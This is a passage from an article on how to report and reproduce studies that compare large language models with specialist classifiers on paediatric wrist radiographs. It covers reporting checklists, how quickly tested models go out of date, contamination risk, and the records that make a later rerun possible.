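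Few researchers seem to have used a checklist. Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026), in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, found that 211 of 216 studies on summarising medical text cited no reporting standard. Those studies date from 2023 to 2025, so many were too early to use the newest standards.

### What the checklists cover

Park and colleagues updated MI-CLEAR-LLM in late 2025 to cover programming interfaces and models that researchers run themselves. The table lists its eight categories and what Haupt and colleagues reported for each.

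| Category | Main details to report | Wrist study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, developer, date of use | Three snapshots, August to September 2025 |
| Access | Website, programming interface or own computer | Programming interfaces |
| Input | Type and format of the data | Original PNG files |
| Adaptation | Method, and whether the weights changed | None |
| Prompt design | Full text and reasons for the wording | Full text in a supplement |
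| Prompt execution | Separate requests or one conversation | One radiograph at a time |
| Randomness | Temperature, number of attempts, how answers were combined | Temperature 0, no repeats reported |
| Test data | Overlap with training or prompt development | Public images, model training data unknown |

The wrist study does well on MI-CLEAR-LLM, but that list covers only the language model's half of the comparison. Haupt and colleagues could have satisfied every category without reporting the classifier's threshold or even its name. The list also has no items for parsers or refusals. Park and colleagues deliberately kept it short and focused on the use of language models, and they refer researchers to broader guidelines for the rest.

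One of their examples of good reporting is misleading. It comes from a study that set the temperature to 0, "thus removing the randomness".

TRIPOD-LLM, one of the broader guidelines, adapts an older guideline for models that predict a diagnosis or prognosis. Park and colleagues explain that such guidelines cover a whole paper, from title to conclusions, and tend to include items that apply to all clinical AI. That makes them more useful when a classifier is involved. STARD-AI, a guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy with AI, is also relevant because both models being compared make diagnoses.

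General guidelines can still omit problems specific to these comparisons. For their review, Suh and colleagues combined items from MI-CLEAR-LLM and TRIPOD-LLM into a list that covers comparisons with human readers but not with classifiers. Khoruzhaya and colleagues examined existing standards, including TRIPOD-LLM and STARD-AI, and concluded that only their own checklist covers how to validate a language model that judges another model's answers. They have an interest in that conclusion, but the gap matters for any study that uses a language model to score free-text diagnoses. Their checklist requires studies to report the judging model's version, prompts and agreement with human raters.

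Newer checklists keep appearing. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen (2026), in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, published an international consensus guideline in February 2026 that also covers imaging. Whichever checklist researchers use, a comparison with a classifier should also report:

- why they chose that classifier, and what images it trained on
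- how they set its threshold
- how the two models' inputs differed
- how they scored refusals and unreadable answers.

Complete reporting doesn't make a comparison fair, but it lets readers find out where it was unfair.

### Out of date on arrival

The wrist study appeared about nine months after its tests ended, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the meantime. A critic could reasonably question the study's value, because a hospital can't buy models that no longer exist and newer ones can be far better, as the image-alignment study found for OpenAI models released two months apart. Old results can also mislead. Haupt and colleagues write that "current general-purpose LLMs do not reliably detect subtle radiographic abnormalities", although two of their three models had been unavailable for months when the article came out.

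The choice of an older model was part of the problem, along with slow publication. Google released the tested snapshot of Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024, and its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was generally available by June 2025, two months before the tests began. The snapshot was about a year old when the tests ended and about 21 months old when the article appeared. Testing the newest models would have helped at least as much as publishing faster.

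A defender could reply that the study documents tools people were using. Parents could upload X-rays to these companies' chatbots in 2025, and someone investigating a fracture missed that year would want to know how well the models performed. The study also gives other teams a method and a baseline. The radiographs are public and the prompts are in the supplement, so a team could test a new model with 2,298 requests.

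The reply justifies publishing the results but not using the word "current". A conclusion that names the snapshots and the test dates stays true after the models are no longer available. Once a journal accepts the paper, authors could also run the newest models on the same images and report the results alongside the original ones.

Later reruns on public images also carry a higher risk of contamination. GRAZPEDWRI-DX has been public since 2022, so a model trained in 2026 has had more opportunity to learn its labels than one trained in 2024. Testing on a few hundred new, private radiographs would be a useful check.

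### Records that make a rerun possible

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Snapshot, interface version and dates of use | Identifying the model that answered |
| Full prompts and all settings | Asking a new model the same question in the same way |
| List of test images, and the files as sent | Giving a new model the same pictures |
| Every raw output | Rescoring the answers after the model has gone |
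| Parser, including the version of any judge model | Applying the same scoring rules |
| Classifier weights, code, threshold and score for each image | Running the same specialist on new images |

Settings include the limit on answer length. In a test by Verma, Qwen3-8B scored 93.2% on maths problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 0.1% with a limit of eight, which left it no room to reach an answer.

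Papers should provide the exact model names and prompts in a file that others can copy. The wrist article prints the date in Claude's snapshot name as "20,241,022", and a request copied with those commas would fail even if the model still existed.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends keeping the transcripts where possible, or at least a sample of outputs, when a provider may change or withdraw a model. Keeping all the outputs is much better, because readers can then see how much of a result depends on the parser, even if the model is no longer available. Verma scored one fixed set of outputs with three parsers and got accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%. Readers can also compare GPT-4o with a model from 2027 image by image, without access to GPT-4o. The wrist study's three models produced only 6,894 replies, which would fit in a small file.

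Private hospital images are harder to share than public ones, and a model's outputs may repeat details about a patient. The hospital can keep both and run new models on the images on request.

Researchers can also include a general-purpose model with downloadable weights, such as Gemma 4, and store it with the software that runs it. A later team would run the stored model first. If it gets nearly the same score as before, the team has probably reproduced the images, prompts and parser correctly, and can test a new model under the same conditions.
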